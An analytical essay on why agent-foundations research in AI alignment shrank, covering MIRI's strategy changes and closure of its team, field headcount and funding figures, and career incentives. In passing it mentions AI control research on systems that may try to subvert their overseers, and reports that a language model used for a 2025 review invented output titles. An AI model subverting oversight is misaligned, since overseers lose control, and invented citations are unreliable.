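The diamond problem from MIRI's founding agenda poses a different task for different researchers. Someone building an AI from scratch has to write "make diamond" into its design. Someone trying to clear up a confusion asks what it means for two very different models of the world to contain the same thing. Someone with a trained network has to find whatever in it corresponds to diamond, if anything does.

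Much of the evidence that MIRI meant to build the AI itself comes from Wei Dai, whose ideas on decision theory influenced the institute. Commenting on Ngo's retrospective, he described a plan for a small team, potentially with only one philosopher, to build a "Friendly AI" that would repeatedly improve itself. He said this was MIRI's stated plan around 2013 and could not recall MIRI clearly retracting it until much later. Someone who worked there from 2015 to 2017 had also told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards human-level AI. He said that by 2016 MIRI was moving from an AI that would work out humanity's values and act on them to one that would carry out a single decisive task.

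Ngo suspected that Dai was overstating how well this summed up MIRI's strategy, and asked for evidence that MIRI still held the plan in 2016. Dai's only evidence for those later years was a second-hand report and the lack of a retraction, which is fairly weak. Ngo also thought that this kind of plan "failed gracefully", because its first step was to solve the theory, and a team that got stuck there would never have built anything dangerous.

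Whatever MIRI intended, a small non-profit is very unlikely to build the first human-level AI from an unfinished theory while large companies are approaching it with neural networks. At least one current theorist, Altair, has also given up on the original vision. He writes in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that he doesn't see a successful path in which a single dominant AI works out human values and maximises the universe for them, though he still works on agent foundations.

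MIRI had described its research in more modest terms well before its team left. *What just happened?* recounts that in 2015 Soares said the guiding question was what people would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". MIRI called this "deconfusion". The puzzle of the $5 and $10 bills is a good example, since the program has all the time it needs to search for proofs and still takes the smaller bill. In 2018 Yudkowsky repeatedly warned readers against drawing direct links from MIRI's research to possible applications. Success at deconfusion does not depend on who builds the first powerful AI or how they build it.

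### Using theory on other people's networks

Ngo is now excited about agent foundations for a different reason. His argument starts from Christiano's idea of "prosaic" AI, which is human-level AI built without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Christiano wanted to work out how to align such systems. MIRI doubted anyone could, and thought people needed to understand intelligence much more deeply first.

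In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that both sides treated this deeper understanding as useful mainly for building an aligned AI from scratch, and overlooked the possibility that companies would build the AI without understanding intelligence and somebody would then use such an understanding to align it. He suspects that Christiano mistakenly treated building and aligning as separate, successive steps. He says we should expect developers to apply alignment techniques throughout the building process, so a system made mostly by ordinary machine learning could still depend on deep theory for its alignment. The phrase "prosaic AI alignment" made this harder to see, because it can mean either the alignment of prosaic AI or a prosaic way of aligning AI.

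Ngo's argument shows that the combination is coherent, but not that it will work. A stronger case would include an agent-foundations result that somebody had used to make a trained network safer. Dewey's complaint that early results should already apply to existing systems is most damaging here, because researchers have the networks to try them on. Ngo also has a stake in the answer, since he is now an agent-foundations researcher. He concedes that readers could see him as "talking my book", although he was fairly dismissive of the subject for his first five years in AI safety.

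Whether the loss of the plan to build a safe AI from theory damages the other two aims depends on why the plan failed. If it failed only because other people built AI sooner by another route, the puzzles about agency are as open as before, and a solution could now be used on existing networks. But if it failed because agency has no useful general theory, all three aims fail. We can't tell which explanation is true from the history of who built what.

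MIRI's own reason, lack of time, is a stronger objection to Ngo's position than it first appears, because a theory can help align neural networks only if it arrives in time to be used. Deconfusion therefore has a deadline as safety research, even though it has none as philosophy. Ngo thinks many people in the field should panic less about short timelines, and his position seems to depend on his being right about that, unless partial results turn out to be useful early.

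### Neither mathematics nor science

If a theory of agents can take decades to become useful, people need some way to judge it in the meantime. In *Agent foundations*, published in August 2025, Altair argues that the usual standards of science and mathematics do not quite fit Altair's own work, which uses mathematics to study something real. Scientists look for a theory that explains their observations and then test its predictions, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that do not have to describe anything real.

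Altair thinks AI reverses the usual problem in science. People already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the algorithms by which systems learn. They want to know what follows from those laws, for example that many AI systems with different goals would seek the same kinds of power and resources. Altair believes he needs to understand the information he has better, rather than gather more. He writes that what people know already contains the answers, just as axioms already determine whether a conjecture is true.

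His model is the theory of computation. He doubts that Archimedes could have discovered it, because nothing in Archimedes' experience would have suggested the idea of a computing machine. But he thinks that people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked it out if they had needed to, without inventing the transistor. More recently, theorists worked out a lot about quantum computing before the machines existed.

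Altair also claims that Alan Turing studied computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters doubted this. One recalled from a biography that Turing was trying to solve a pure mathematics problem set by David Hilbert, and that others only later found his theory convenient. Altair replied that he wasn't very confident of his version. The correction weakens his precedent, because it makes computability theory a case of pure mathematics that happened to become useful, which his critics say is rare.

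A more sympathetic commenter found the comparison with computation clarifying but wasn't sure agents belonged in the same category. Agents might be more like complex systems, where researchers can prove some things but have to observe or simulate the rest. The commenter's example was Kleiber's law, a regular relation between an animal's size and the energy it uses. Geoffrey West and colleagues derived the law from the networks that carry resources around the body, but only after biologists had observed the pattern. If agency is like this, a theorist who makes no observations may never learn what needs proving.

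Altair set himself a stricter standard in the comments than in the essay. One reader compared agent foundations to string theory, whose subject matter is beyond the reach of experiment. Altair answered that he was trying to find a theory that "can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems". He said he worried constantly about whether his assumptions matched reality, and would look for concrete ways to apply a theory once he had one that made strong claims. After a little over three years he had no such theory to test, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more.

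This standard is reasonable, though it is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that current models do not display what Altair is studying. If he still has no testable prediction in the early 2030s, that should count against his approach by his own standard.

Even Altair believes that one more person would do more good by helping to slow AI down than by working on agent foundations, though he thinks his own talent for theory makes him an exception. If everyone in the field agreed with him, very few researchers might work on agent foundations, even if none of them thought it had failed.

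### Can a renamed programme fail?

Defenders of agent foundations can abuse all these distinctions to avoid admitting failure. If the plan to build a safe AI fails, they can say that the real purpose was deconfusion. If deconfusion produces little, they can say that the theory was for neural networks. If MIRI's agenda stalls, they can call some other piece of mathematics agent foundations. If defenders can always change the programme's aim or name, no result would count as failure, so the programme's survival is not evidence in its favour.

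The name is loose enough for this. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, a response to Altair, says that people don't seem to have settled what agent foundations is. *A compositional philosophy of science for agent foundations* uses the term "a bit more broadly" than usual, with more emphasis on hierarchies of agents. In the discussion of Ngo's retrospective, another commenter traced research on deception and interpretability mainly to theoretical alignment and added that this was what agent foundations was doing until about three years ago. On a definition that broad, much of today's experimental work would count as a success for agent foundations.

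Anyone who says that a line of research continues the old programme should name the problems, methods and people that the two share. To the extent that they share these, the success or failure of either should count as evidence about the other. If MIRI's agenda was misconceived, for instance, Demski's planned continuation of it probably is too. Research on incomplete preferences also addresses the shutdown problem and still consists largely of proofs about idealised agents, but it drops the assumption that an agent ranks every pair of outcomes. MIRI's failure to solve the problem counts against this research unless that assumption was what made the problem so hard. Singular learning theory shares neither its central problem nor its origins with MIRI's agenda, so MIRI's exit is very weak evidence against it, and agent foundations shouldn't get the credit if it succeeds.

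Shared methods are the hardest of these links to establish. Altair and Elizabeth, discussing how chaos theory became a field, consider defining a paradigm as a set of methods generally agreed to solve problems. People often call agent foundations "pre-paradigmatic", which suggests that it has no such set yet. "Proving theorems about agents" is too broad a method to show that two programmes are the same, so most of the evidence has to come from shared problems and people.

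Dated records also make it harder to rename a failure quietly. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in an annual series, tracks lines of work that did not succeed. Ngo proposes that people state the beliefs on which their important decisions depend and say publicly when they abandon those beliefs. He has in mind strategic decisions, such as whether to join an AI company, but the rule would work equally well for changes of research aim.

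Soares described deconfusion in 2015, and his 2017 reply to Dewey, with its comparison to Bayesian probability, is close to what Ngo now wants from agent foundations. Both statements came years before MIRI's team left, so neither aim was invented afterwards as an excuse.

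## Whether the work shrank or the rest of the field grew

Agent foundations' share of alignment research fell partly because people left, but mostly because the rest of the field grew.

The most useful figures come from Stephen McAleese, who estimated the size of the field in September 2025. He found organisations through Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, then estimated each one's staff from its website. He counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on safety add up to one. He lists 70 technical organisations, with a founding date, main line of research and FTE count for each. He put the total for active organisations at about 620 FTEs, roughly double the 300 he had estimated in 2022.

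McAleese also fitted a curve to the years since 2010 and estimated that the field grew by 21 per cent a year, slowly until about 2020 and rapidly afterwards. At that rate, a programme that stays the same size loses half its share of the field in under four years.

### From 18 per cent to about 1

McAleese did not calculate a share for agent foundations, but his list contains enough data to do so. The figures below add up the FTEs of every organisation on the list that existed in a given year, using his categories.

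| Year | Agent foundations | All technical safety | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | 56 | 18% |
| 2020 | 12 | 154 | 7.8% |
| 2023 | 18 | 542 | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 8 | 624 | 1.3% |
| 2025, if MIRI's ten had stayed | 18 | 634 | 2.8% |

In 2015 all ten were at MIRI. Of the other three organisations, CORAL has two FTEs, Altair's group Dovetail has five and Orthogonal has one.

Between 2015 and 2023, the number of people working on agent foundations rose from 10 to 18, while their share of the field fell more than fivefold. The share could fall without anyone leaving because the number of people doing other technical safety work grew from 46 to 524. Agent foundations would have needed about 134 people to keep its 18 per cent share until 2025.

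Then MIRI closed its team. Without the closure, the 2025 share would have been about 2.8 per cent, so growth elsewhere accounts for roughly nine tenths of the fall since 2015, measured in percentage points. The closure was a major loss for agent foundations, removing more than half of the people on the list, but it hardly changed the share because the share was already so small. The same ten people made up 18 per cent of the field in 2015 and would have made up 1.6 per cent in 2025.

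The decline is therefore limited evidence of failure, because the premise that people leave failing work can apply only to those ten, and one employer's decision accounts for all of them. The rest of the fall comes from people who never worked on agent foundations. Their choices would be evidence against agent foundations if they had looked at it closely and turned it down, but many probably never considered it. Three organisations that test what AI models can do and how they behave (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute) all date from 2023 and have 100 full-time-equivalent staff between them. The UK government's hiring of fifty people to test models doesn't imply any judgement about decision theory.

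### What could be wrong with the count

McAleese gives each organisation a single figure, so the calculation applies its recent staffing to every year since it began. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as 30 people in every year from 2010. The effect is probably large. For 2022 his list adds up to 406 FTEs, whereas his estimate at the time was about 300. Some of the gap must come from organisations he had missed in 2022, but some is likely to be people who joined later.

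If the early field was smaller than the list implies, agent foundations started with a larger share of it, and that share fell more steeply. For example, if DeepMind had employed only five safety researchers in 2015 (an invented figure), MIRI's ten would have been 32 per cent of the field.

The same problem makes the rise from 10 to 18 less certain. The list includes MIRI as ten agent-foundations researchers throughout, even from 2017 to 2020, when it worked mainly on other things. It includes Dovetail as five from 2022, though Altair himself put it at two for 2024. With his figure, the total for 2023 would be 15. It is fairly safe to say that the number of people did not collapse before 2024, but the list cannot establish that it nearly doubled.

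The count also omits academics who work on safety outside organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, as well as most independent researchers. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, objected that McAleese had counted only people at such organisations, and that this significantly understates the field. McAleese agreed. The researcher also thought the centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 McAleese had listed, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing.

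The missing academics probably work mostly on other things, so including them would lower agent foundations' share of the field. But several theorists work alone or on small grants, and including them would raise it. The clearest example is Demski, who planned to carry on after MIRI but has no entry of his own, so he dropped out of the count when the team closed. The true figures for 2025 would be 18 people and 2.8 per cent if all ten people McAleese counted at MIRI had carried on elsewhere, and 8 people and 1.3 per cent if none had.

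McAleese's figures also contain smaller errors. Apart Research, which runs short research competitions, appears twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40, and the rows add up to 649, not the stated 645. Neither error matters much here, since removing the larger Apart entry only raises the 2025 share from 1.3 to 1.4 per cent.

None of these errors looks big enough to reverse the result. Even if McAleese had missed twenty agent-foundations researchers and nobody else, the 2025 share would be 4.3 per cent, less than a quarter of the 2015 figure. The fall in share is therefore well established, although the exact 2025 figure of 1.3 per cent is not.

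Deciding what to count as theory is harder. McAleese puts ARC, with four FTEs, in a separate category, theoretical AI safety research. Adding it to agent foundations brings the total to 12, or 1.9 per cent. He classes two other groups as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models, although both start from mathematical theory. Timaeus, with eight FTEs, uses singular learning theory, and Simplex, with two, uses computational mechanics. Including them brings the total to 22, or 3.5 per cent. On the broadest of these counts, the share of theoretical alignment in 2025 would be nearly three times that of agent foundations, but still small.

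With numbers this low, one new organisation can noticeably change theory's share of the field. Sequent began after McAleese made his count. If it reached 40 staff, the lower end of its target, and all of them did theory, adding them to the 2025 list would bring the combined share of agent foundations, ARC and Sequent to 7.8 per cent.

### Counting by research agenda

The annual *Shallow review of technical AI safety* offers a partial check, because it estimates FTEs for each line of research instead of each organisation and so can include people whom McAleese's method misses. The check is not fully independent, because McAleese worked with technicalities, Stag and others on the 2024 edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024).

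Four theoretical agendas are easy to match between the 2024 edition and the one Arb Research published in December 2025. The last row, included for comparison, covers what the compilers call iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model by rewarding or correcting its output.

| Line of research | FTEs, 2024 | FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of agents that learn) | 3 | 3 |
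| ARC's heuristic arguments | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Formal models of corrigibility and power-seeking | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Iterative alignment | 1,000+ | over 500 |

These figures show no decline in the size of the surviving theoretical agendas after MIRI closed its team, but the ranges are so wide that they would probably miss one. An agenda that went from nine people to two, or from two to nine, would stay in the range of 1 to 10.

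The estimates in the bottom row are too imprecise to show a trend. The compilers' estimate for iterative alignment was about 1,000 in 2023, over 1,000 in 2024 and over 500 in 2025. Read as a series, these figures would imply that mainstream alignment work was collapsing, which nobody believes. Nothing suggests that AI companies halved their post-training teams (the people who adjust a model after its initial training) while the industry was expanding. "Over 500" doesn't strictly contradict "over 1,000", and Arb Research adds that the number is right only "in some sense". The much smaller numbers for theory are no better evidence of a trend.

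The share in this row also depends on who is included in the total. McAleese counts 85 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined, so his total cannot include most of the 500 or more people working on iterative alignment. Including them would bring agent foundations' share in 2025 below 1 per cent. Whether they belong in the total depends on whether getting a chatbot to follow instructions is alignment research or ordinary product development. The 2024 compilers called this work a "non-agenda" but included it.

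The 2025 estimates for eight theoretical agendas, leaving out the one headed "agent foundations", add up to between 14 and 73 FTEs. Besides the four in the table, the eight include "tiling agents", the study of how an agent could modify itself and keep its goals, and "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that a safety method would work if it had enough data, time and computing power. The range isn't a proper headcount, because one person can appear under several agendas. Demski is listed under both agent foundations and tiling agents, and Wentworth under both natural abstractions and corrigibility.

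Still, most of that range lies above the 12 people McAleese lists under agent foundations and ARC. This supports the suspicion that his method misses theorists, though the reviews also define theory more broadly. Even on the broadest sensible reading of the reviews, theory is several times smaller than iterative alignment alone.

The names are more informative than the ranges. The 2024 compilers listed "MIRI Agent Foundations" under "Graveyard", their section for work they knew to be inactive, and noted that some of its members still worked on alignment elsewhere. They named five people in Altair's group. A year later, Arb Research listed the same five under agent foundations, plus Demski, Sam Eisenstat and Thane Ruthenis. The increase from five to eight may be an artefact of the headings, since Altair's group had its own entry in 2024 and shared one with other people in 2025. The lists are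 also incomplete, and Arb Research warns in its *Methodology* that omitting a researcher is not strong evidence about that person's relevance.

So the evidence on headcount is weaker than the evidence on share. MIRI's team closed, but elsewhere a few people kept working on agent foundations, and somewhat more worked on other theory. Whether the total is higher or lower than it was ten years ago depends on how many of MIRI's former staff carried on and how many theorists were left out of the counts, and nobody seems to have measured either.

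### Counting papers

Output could have fallen even if the number of researchers held steady, and it could also have held steady after they scattered. The reviews give some evidence about output too. Arb Research's 2025 edition lists ten outputs under agent foundations for the year to November, and 65 under all nine theoretical agendas. Those 65 are about 8 per cent of the roughly 800 links in the whole review. The entry on attacking current models to see how they misbehave has 57 outputs by itself.

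Theorists account for 8 per cent of the links and 1 or 2 per cent of the people, but this doesn't show that they are unusually productive. The compilers chose examples for each agenda, so a small agenda with ten examples looks larger than it is beside a huge one with sixteen. They also went through every post on the Alignment Forum, a website where many theorists publish, but searched for academic papers mainly by keyword and author. A short forum post and a long experimental paper each count as one link.

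Comparisons over time are even less reliable. The 2023 edition had about 200 links, the 2024 edition about 300 and the 2025 edition about 800. Arb Research's explanation is "We looked harder and the field has grown." In 2024 the compilers spent about an hour on each entry and described their criterion for inclusion as "vibes". In 2025 they spent about two hours, collected more than 3,000 candidate links with software, and used a language model for a first sort before checking the results by hand. They also redrew the categories, grouping work less by its best-known researchers and more by the kind of solution it offers. Because the methods changed, nobody could say how much of a rise or fall in theory links between editions reflected a change in the amount of theory work.

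The automation also introduced errors. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with an entry in the 2025 review, reported that the titles of all three outputs in that entry were invented, although the links led to real work. The commenter also found an invented critique with a placeholder for a link. The compilers say they gave language models only simple tasks and reviewed the results closely, so this may have been an isolated failure, but it is still a reason not to rely heavily on a count of ten.

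An earlier study, published by Jan Kirchner and colleagues in 2022, avoided some of these problems by working from the texts themselves. They collected the alignment literature and used an algorithm to group it by topic. They found that the field was growing quickly and that several subfields were developing side by side. This is consistent with newer subfields overtaking theoretical work, but the study is now mainly of historical interest, since it came out two years before MIRI closed its team and before the large testing organisations of 2023 existed. Repeating it with one fixed method for every year would be the most direct way to find out whether theoretical output fell. The annual review's compilers have considered updating it continuously, which could serve the same purpose if they kept dated copies and stable categories.

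For now, we can say only that output did not stop. The ten items from 2025 include work by Altair and Wentworth, and a paper by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter on the old problem of how agents like AIXI go wrong when they are embedded in the world. The 2024 compilers warned that "activity is not the same as progress", and a list of titles can't show whether Wyeth and Hutter are any closer to solving the problem.

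## Why researchers and funders left

MIRI closed its agent-foundations team after seven years of changes in strategy. It explained most of these changes publicly and mentioned a shortage of time in nearly every explanation. But its leaders also had little hope for agent foundations, so a shortage of time is probably not the whole reason.

### The project that "largely failed"

In August 2016 MIRI planned to make progress on agent foundations and to begin its second agenda, on machine learning. By April 2017 its senior staff expected human-level AI sooner than they had before. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gives as one reason that AI research was visibly attracting more excitement and money. In 2017 they also started a new set of projects, which became MIRI's largest research effort. Soares said he was most excited about the attempt to find practical foundations for alignable AI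 that did not depend on gradient descent, the gradual adjustment through which neural networks learn.

Late in 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on these projects but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the work had "largely failed", meaning he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) likewise expresses disappointment only with the new research.

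MIRI was pursuing agent foundations alongside the newer projects, so the phrase should not be read as a verdict on that research. MIRI chose two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of 2020, which suggests that it had not yet given up on agent foundations. One was Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames", which describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. The other was Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism", which models how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one can consider.

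Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the 2017 work badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was flawed, and he still had some hope for the theory. But he thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon powerful AI might arrive. He argued that a field with a deadline should drop slow projects for ones with a real chance of shaping the first such systems. MIRI's leaders later applied much the same reasoning to agent foundations.

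### How the team closed

Over the next two years MIRI looked for better plans and kept its agent foundations team going without trying to expand it. Money was not the obstacle. MIRI (2024) reports that its annual spending from 2019 to 2023 ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020. It held no formal fundraiser from 2020 to 2023 and expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years.

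In January 2024 MIRI explained why it was turning to policy and communications. Alignment research, including its own, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and MIRI's leaders had less hope than before that anyone would find a technical solution in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. Politicians and the public were also taking warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted. MIRI thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

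MIRI still promised to continue its research and mentioned expanding the research team. In April it repeated in a newsletter that it was supporting various technical programmes, but the agent foundations team left at the end of June.

In an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, reported in a footnote to the January update, the median forecast was nine years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas. The mean was 14.6 years, but one person answered 52, and most expected AGI in under ten years.

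Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the new strategy in a dissent that MIRI published with the update. She argued that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term and that MIRI should hire more empirical researchers. She also wanted it to use its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that could support regulation. Her case for research did not necessarily extend to the work the team had been doing.

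Another footnote gives a reason that doesn't depend on timelines. Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that people at their current level of intelligence should not attempt technical alignment. They wanted humanity to enhance its intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. If they are right, another twenty years would not help today's theorists much. But this was a judgement about how hard alignment is, and it applies equally to experimental work.

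Before parting with the team, MIRI considered giving it a different focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding. MIRI gave no detailed reason for rejecting these options, saying only that parting ways "made the most sense". A deadline doesn't easily explain the choice, because hosting a self-funded group would probably have taken few of MIRI's resources.

MIRI was now calling for a halt to AI development. A commenter on the newsletter asked why, if the benefit of a halt is more time, MIRI didn't sponsor research for people to do in that time. A MIRI employee replied beneath the organization's announcement that its leaders lacked enough "aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it. The employee thought the research was good to have, on balance, and said MIRI still sponsored some other alignment work.

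This reply is the best evidence that MIRI's leaders were judging the programme as well as the time left. It is still ambiguous. They may have had little hope because the mathematics was misconceived, or because they thought even a long halt would be too short. There may also have been practical reasons to separate. Another commenter, who was helping the team find a new legal home, at first thought the closure was a really bad move. After talking to the team, this person decided the theorists would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, where they could raise their own money and set their own agendas.

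Demski gives a less clear-cut account of his departure in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*. The decision to leave took up much of his research time in the first half of 2024, and by August he had been out of a job for a little over a month. Several people inside and outside MIRI thought he should keep doing roughly what he had been doing, which suggests that at least some people at MIRI did not consider his research a dead end.

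Demski also thought that MIRI's policy of keeping most of its research private by default had slowed the work considerably by cutting researchers off from feedback, though some people at MIRI disagreed. If he is right, the leaders' own policy caused part of the slow progress they gave as a reason for stopping.

### What a deadline does to sound research

A deadline can matter a lot even to research that would eventually succeed. Suppose a programme takes 20 years on average to succeed and, until it does, has the same chance of succeeding each year. Its chance of success within T years is then 1 − exp(−T/20), where exp(−T/20) is the chance that it is still unfinished. The 20-year average is invented, but two of the deadlines below come from MIRI's poll.

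| Years until the deadline | Chance of success in time |
|---|---|
| 30 | 78% |
| 14.6 (mean forecast at MIRI) | 52% |
| 9 (median forecast at MIRI) | 36% |
| 5 | 22% |

Someone who expected AGI in 30 years and now expects it in nine should cut the programme's chances of success by more than half, even if they have learned nothing new about the mathematics. MIRI's leaders seem to have revised their forecast in roughly this way, since they wrote in 2024 that AGI no longer seemed likely to take 30 years or more.

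MIRI's leaders must have thought agent foundations had much less than a 36 per cent chance of solving alignment. They considered policy work very unlikely to succeed, so they would surely have kept agent foundations if they had thought its chances were that high.

The deadline still matters if they were that pessimistic. If the research would take, say, 200 years on average, its chance of success is 14 per cent with 30 years to go and 4 per cent with nine. If campaigning for a halt has a 6 per cent chance (another invented number), the research is the better choice with 30 years left and the worse one with nine. So a deadline can lead people to stop sound work even when the alternative is poor, provided that the alternative doesn't need as long. But the leaders would have to believe that the research is very slow, and somebody who thinks a theory would take two centuries is close to calling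 the research a dead end.

The assumption of a constant rate could be wrong in either direction. Theorists also have to finish early enough for somebody to apply the theory. If applying it takes three years, a nine-year deadline leaves six years for research, and the chance in the original example falls from 36 to 26 per cent.

AI could also speed up the research. In AFFINE's account of a theory seminar it held in 2026, Demski reports that a recent version of Claude had passed "some sort of tipping point" for him and let him keep making progress. If such help doubled the rate, the chance of success within nine years would rise to 59 per cent. The commenter who was helping MIRI's former team had wanted to keep the research going so that AI could speed it up. The seminar's organisers are more cautious, because they expect AI to improve faster at solving well-defined problems than at working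 out which problems to pose, and they think the second skill is what the field lacks.

People also disagree about how long the deadline is. In its December 2025 review, Arb Research collected what leaders of the large AI companies had said about when AI would fully automate AI research. One company gave mid-2027, and another gave a range from 2028 to 2035. Measured from the start of 2026, the programme in the example has a 7 per cent chance of finishing by mid-2027 and a 39 per cent chance of finishing by the end of 2035. The MIRI researcher who expected AGI in 52 years would have given it a 93 per cent chance of finishing in time. People who agreed completely about the mathematics could therefore still disagree about whether to fund it.

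### Where the money went

In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $903,000, and other donors gave about $1.1 million. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, lists MIRI's 2021 revenue as $25.6 million, partly from a large gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. That figure is second-hand, but MIRI says major support in 2020 and 2021 meant it didn't need to raise money for several years.

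So a loss of donors was not why MIRI left research. But the 2020 gifts are weak evidence of what donors thought of agent foundations, because MIRI's largest effort in the preceding years had been the 2017 projects. When the team left, MIRI kept the reserves, and the team's members had to find their own funding. Demski set up a page where people could fund his work directly, which he said he would much prefer to regularly justifying it in grant applications.

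The best record of what theorists have received since then is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). Panels of evaluators estimate how useful each grant would be, and the donor, Jaan Tallinn in this round, makes the final adjustments. The fund recommended $34.33 million in 2025, including about $29 million for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). It has no category for agent foundations, but these seven recipients seem to work mainly on agent foundations or closely related theory.

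| Recipient | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sam Eisenstat's research programme | $593,000 |
| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), two grants | $244,000 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | $140,000 |
| Live Theory | $128,000 |
| Total | $1,795,000 |

The total is about 5 per cent of the whole round and 6 per cent of its AI money. That is larger than the share of technical researchers who work on agent foundations, though the AI money also paid for policy work and campaigning. Adding Timaeus and the Topos Institute, which also do mathematical research, would bring the total to about $2.3 million. But the largest single recommendation, for the AI Futures Project, was $2 million.

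In 2020, the same fund gave MIRI as a whole about half of what it recommended for these seven recipients in 2025. So at least one of MIRI's former funders kept supporting theory after the team closed, and it now supports theorists directly.

MIRI still kept some ties to the team. Soares and MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were two of the six evaluators on the panel that recommended $251,000 of Eisenstat's grant, and half of the grant was to go through MIRI. The fund published only the panel's combined figure, so we can't tell whether either man supported Eisenstat. But MIRI's willingness to handle the money makes its earlier refusal to host the team look a little less like a rejection of the research.

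These sums are small compared with what some experimental groups receive. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does technical safety research, obtained commitments of more than $30 million in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is about 17 times the annual total of the seven theory grants. Its supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. But experiments on large models need expensive computing power, so a funder who valued both kinds of research equally might still spend much more on experiments.

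Governments have begun to pay for related work. The UK's AI Security Institute employed some of Sequent's founders. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious long-term projects, is one of the backers of a call for research on large numbers of AI agents that belong to different people. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers grants of up to $1 million from a fund of up to $10 million. Ngo counts mathematical work on groups of agents as agent foundations, so some theorists may be able to use this money. They will probably have to compete with people who run experiments, since the call is about systems that companies and others deploy.

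This evidence shows a change in how theorists are funded more clearly than a loss of funding. The people at MIRI had worked for an institute with millions in reserve, while most of the money that can be traced to theorists now comes as grants to individuals and very small groups. Whether the total rose or fell is unclear, because MIRI's published spending covers the whole institute and one fund's grants in one year are only part of what theorists receive. Even if the total is unchanged, short grants make agent-foundations research harder to sustain because the work is very slow.

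### Where the jobs are

New researchers have good career reasons to choose experiments. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs a training programme for the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical organisations strongly preferred "Iterators", people who can quickly run experiments on an existing research agenda. MATS calls people who create entirely new lines of research "Connectors". It explained in a reply to a comment that most organisations start with one Connector, who has a new agenda, and everyone else iterates on it.

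Organisations also told MATS that they had too few senior staff to train juniors, so they wanted people who could work almost without supervision. They trusted recommendations from established safety researchers more than credentials or even publications. This probably hurts a small subfield like agent foundations, where a newcomer has few people to learn from and few who could vouch for her to an employer.

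Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experimental work. MATS describes its findings as impressions from interviews, not a quantitative study, and it has not formally checked how accurate its 2024 report on the same subject was. Even if the prediction comes true, theorists may not benefit much, because the new lines of research that Connectors start could also be experimental.

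AFFINE argues that training programmes reinforce the preference for quick results because most expect output within months. This argument is close to Wentworth's selection model. AFFINE has an interest in making it, since it wants support for the alternative.

That alternative was a month-long seminar in the Czech Republic for thirty people, with Demski, Kosoy and Ngo among the mentors. The organisers told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but at first they didn't believe it and tried to guess what the organisers secretly wanted. The organisers eventually told them that they were there to work on ambitious theory, not on experiments or anything they could make much progress on in a month. AFFINE is planning a second seminar and hopes to start a longer fellowship. In its request for funding, the core team proposed to pay itself the minimum wage for two months.

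AI companies offer theorists few openings. Most of the safety teams that Arb Research lists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic study, test or modify trained models. The closest to agent foundations is probably DeepMind's Causal Incentives Working Group, which uses causal diagrams to analyse what agents have reason to do. A company that is about to release a model needs people who can make that model work as intended, whether or not a general theory of agents would be valuable later. MATS also found that jobs putting safety research into products require senior software skills, and that companies fill many of these jobs with engineers they already employ.

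The later careers of MIRI's researchers don't show a general move from theory to experiment. Evan Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris were both at MIRI in 2020. Hubinger now leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, but in 2020 he was already writing mainly about how to align machine-learning systems, so his move is weak evidence about agent foundations. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research on AI control, which aims to get useful work safely out of AI systems that may be trying to subvert their overseers. Stuart Armstrong, a research associate at MIRI in 2020, may have changed direction more, since Arb Research now lists him under methods for guiding a model during its initial training.

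Most of the people closest to agent foundations kept working on it. MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the team were leaving to continue their work as independent researchers. Demski and Kosoy were still teaching theory in 2026, and Arb Research lists Eisenstat under agent foundations. This is only a handful of people, but they knew the research best and could most easily have been disillusioned by it.

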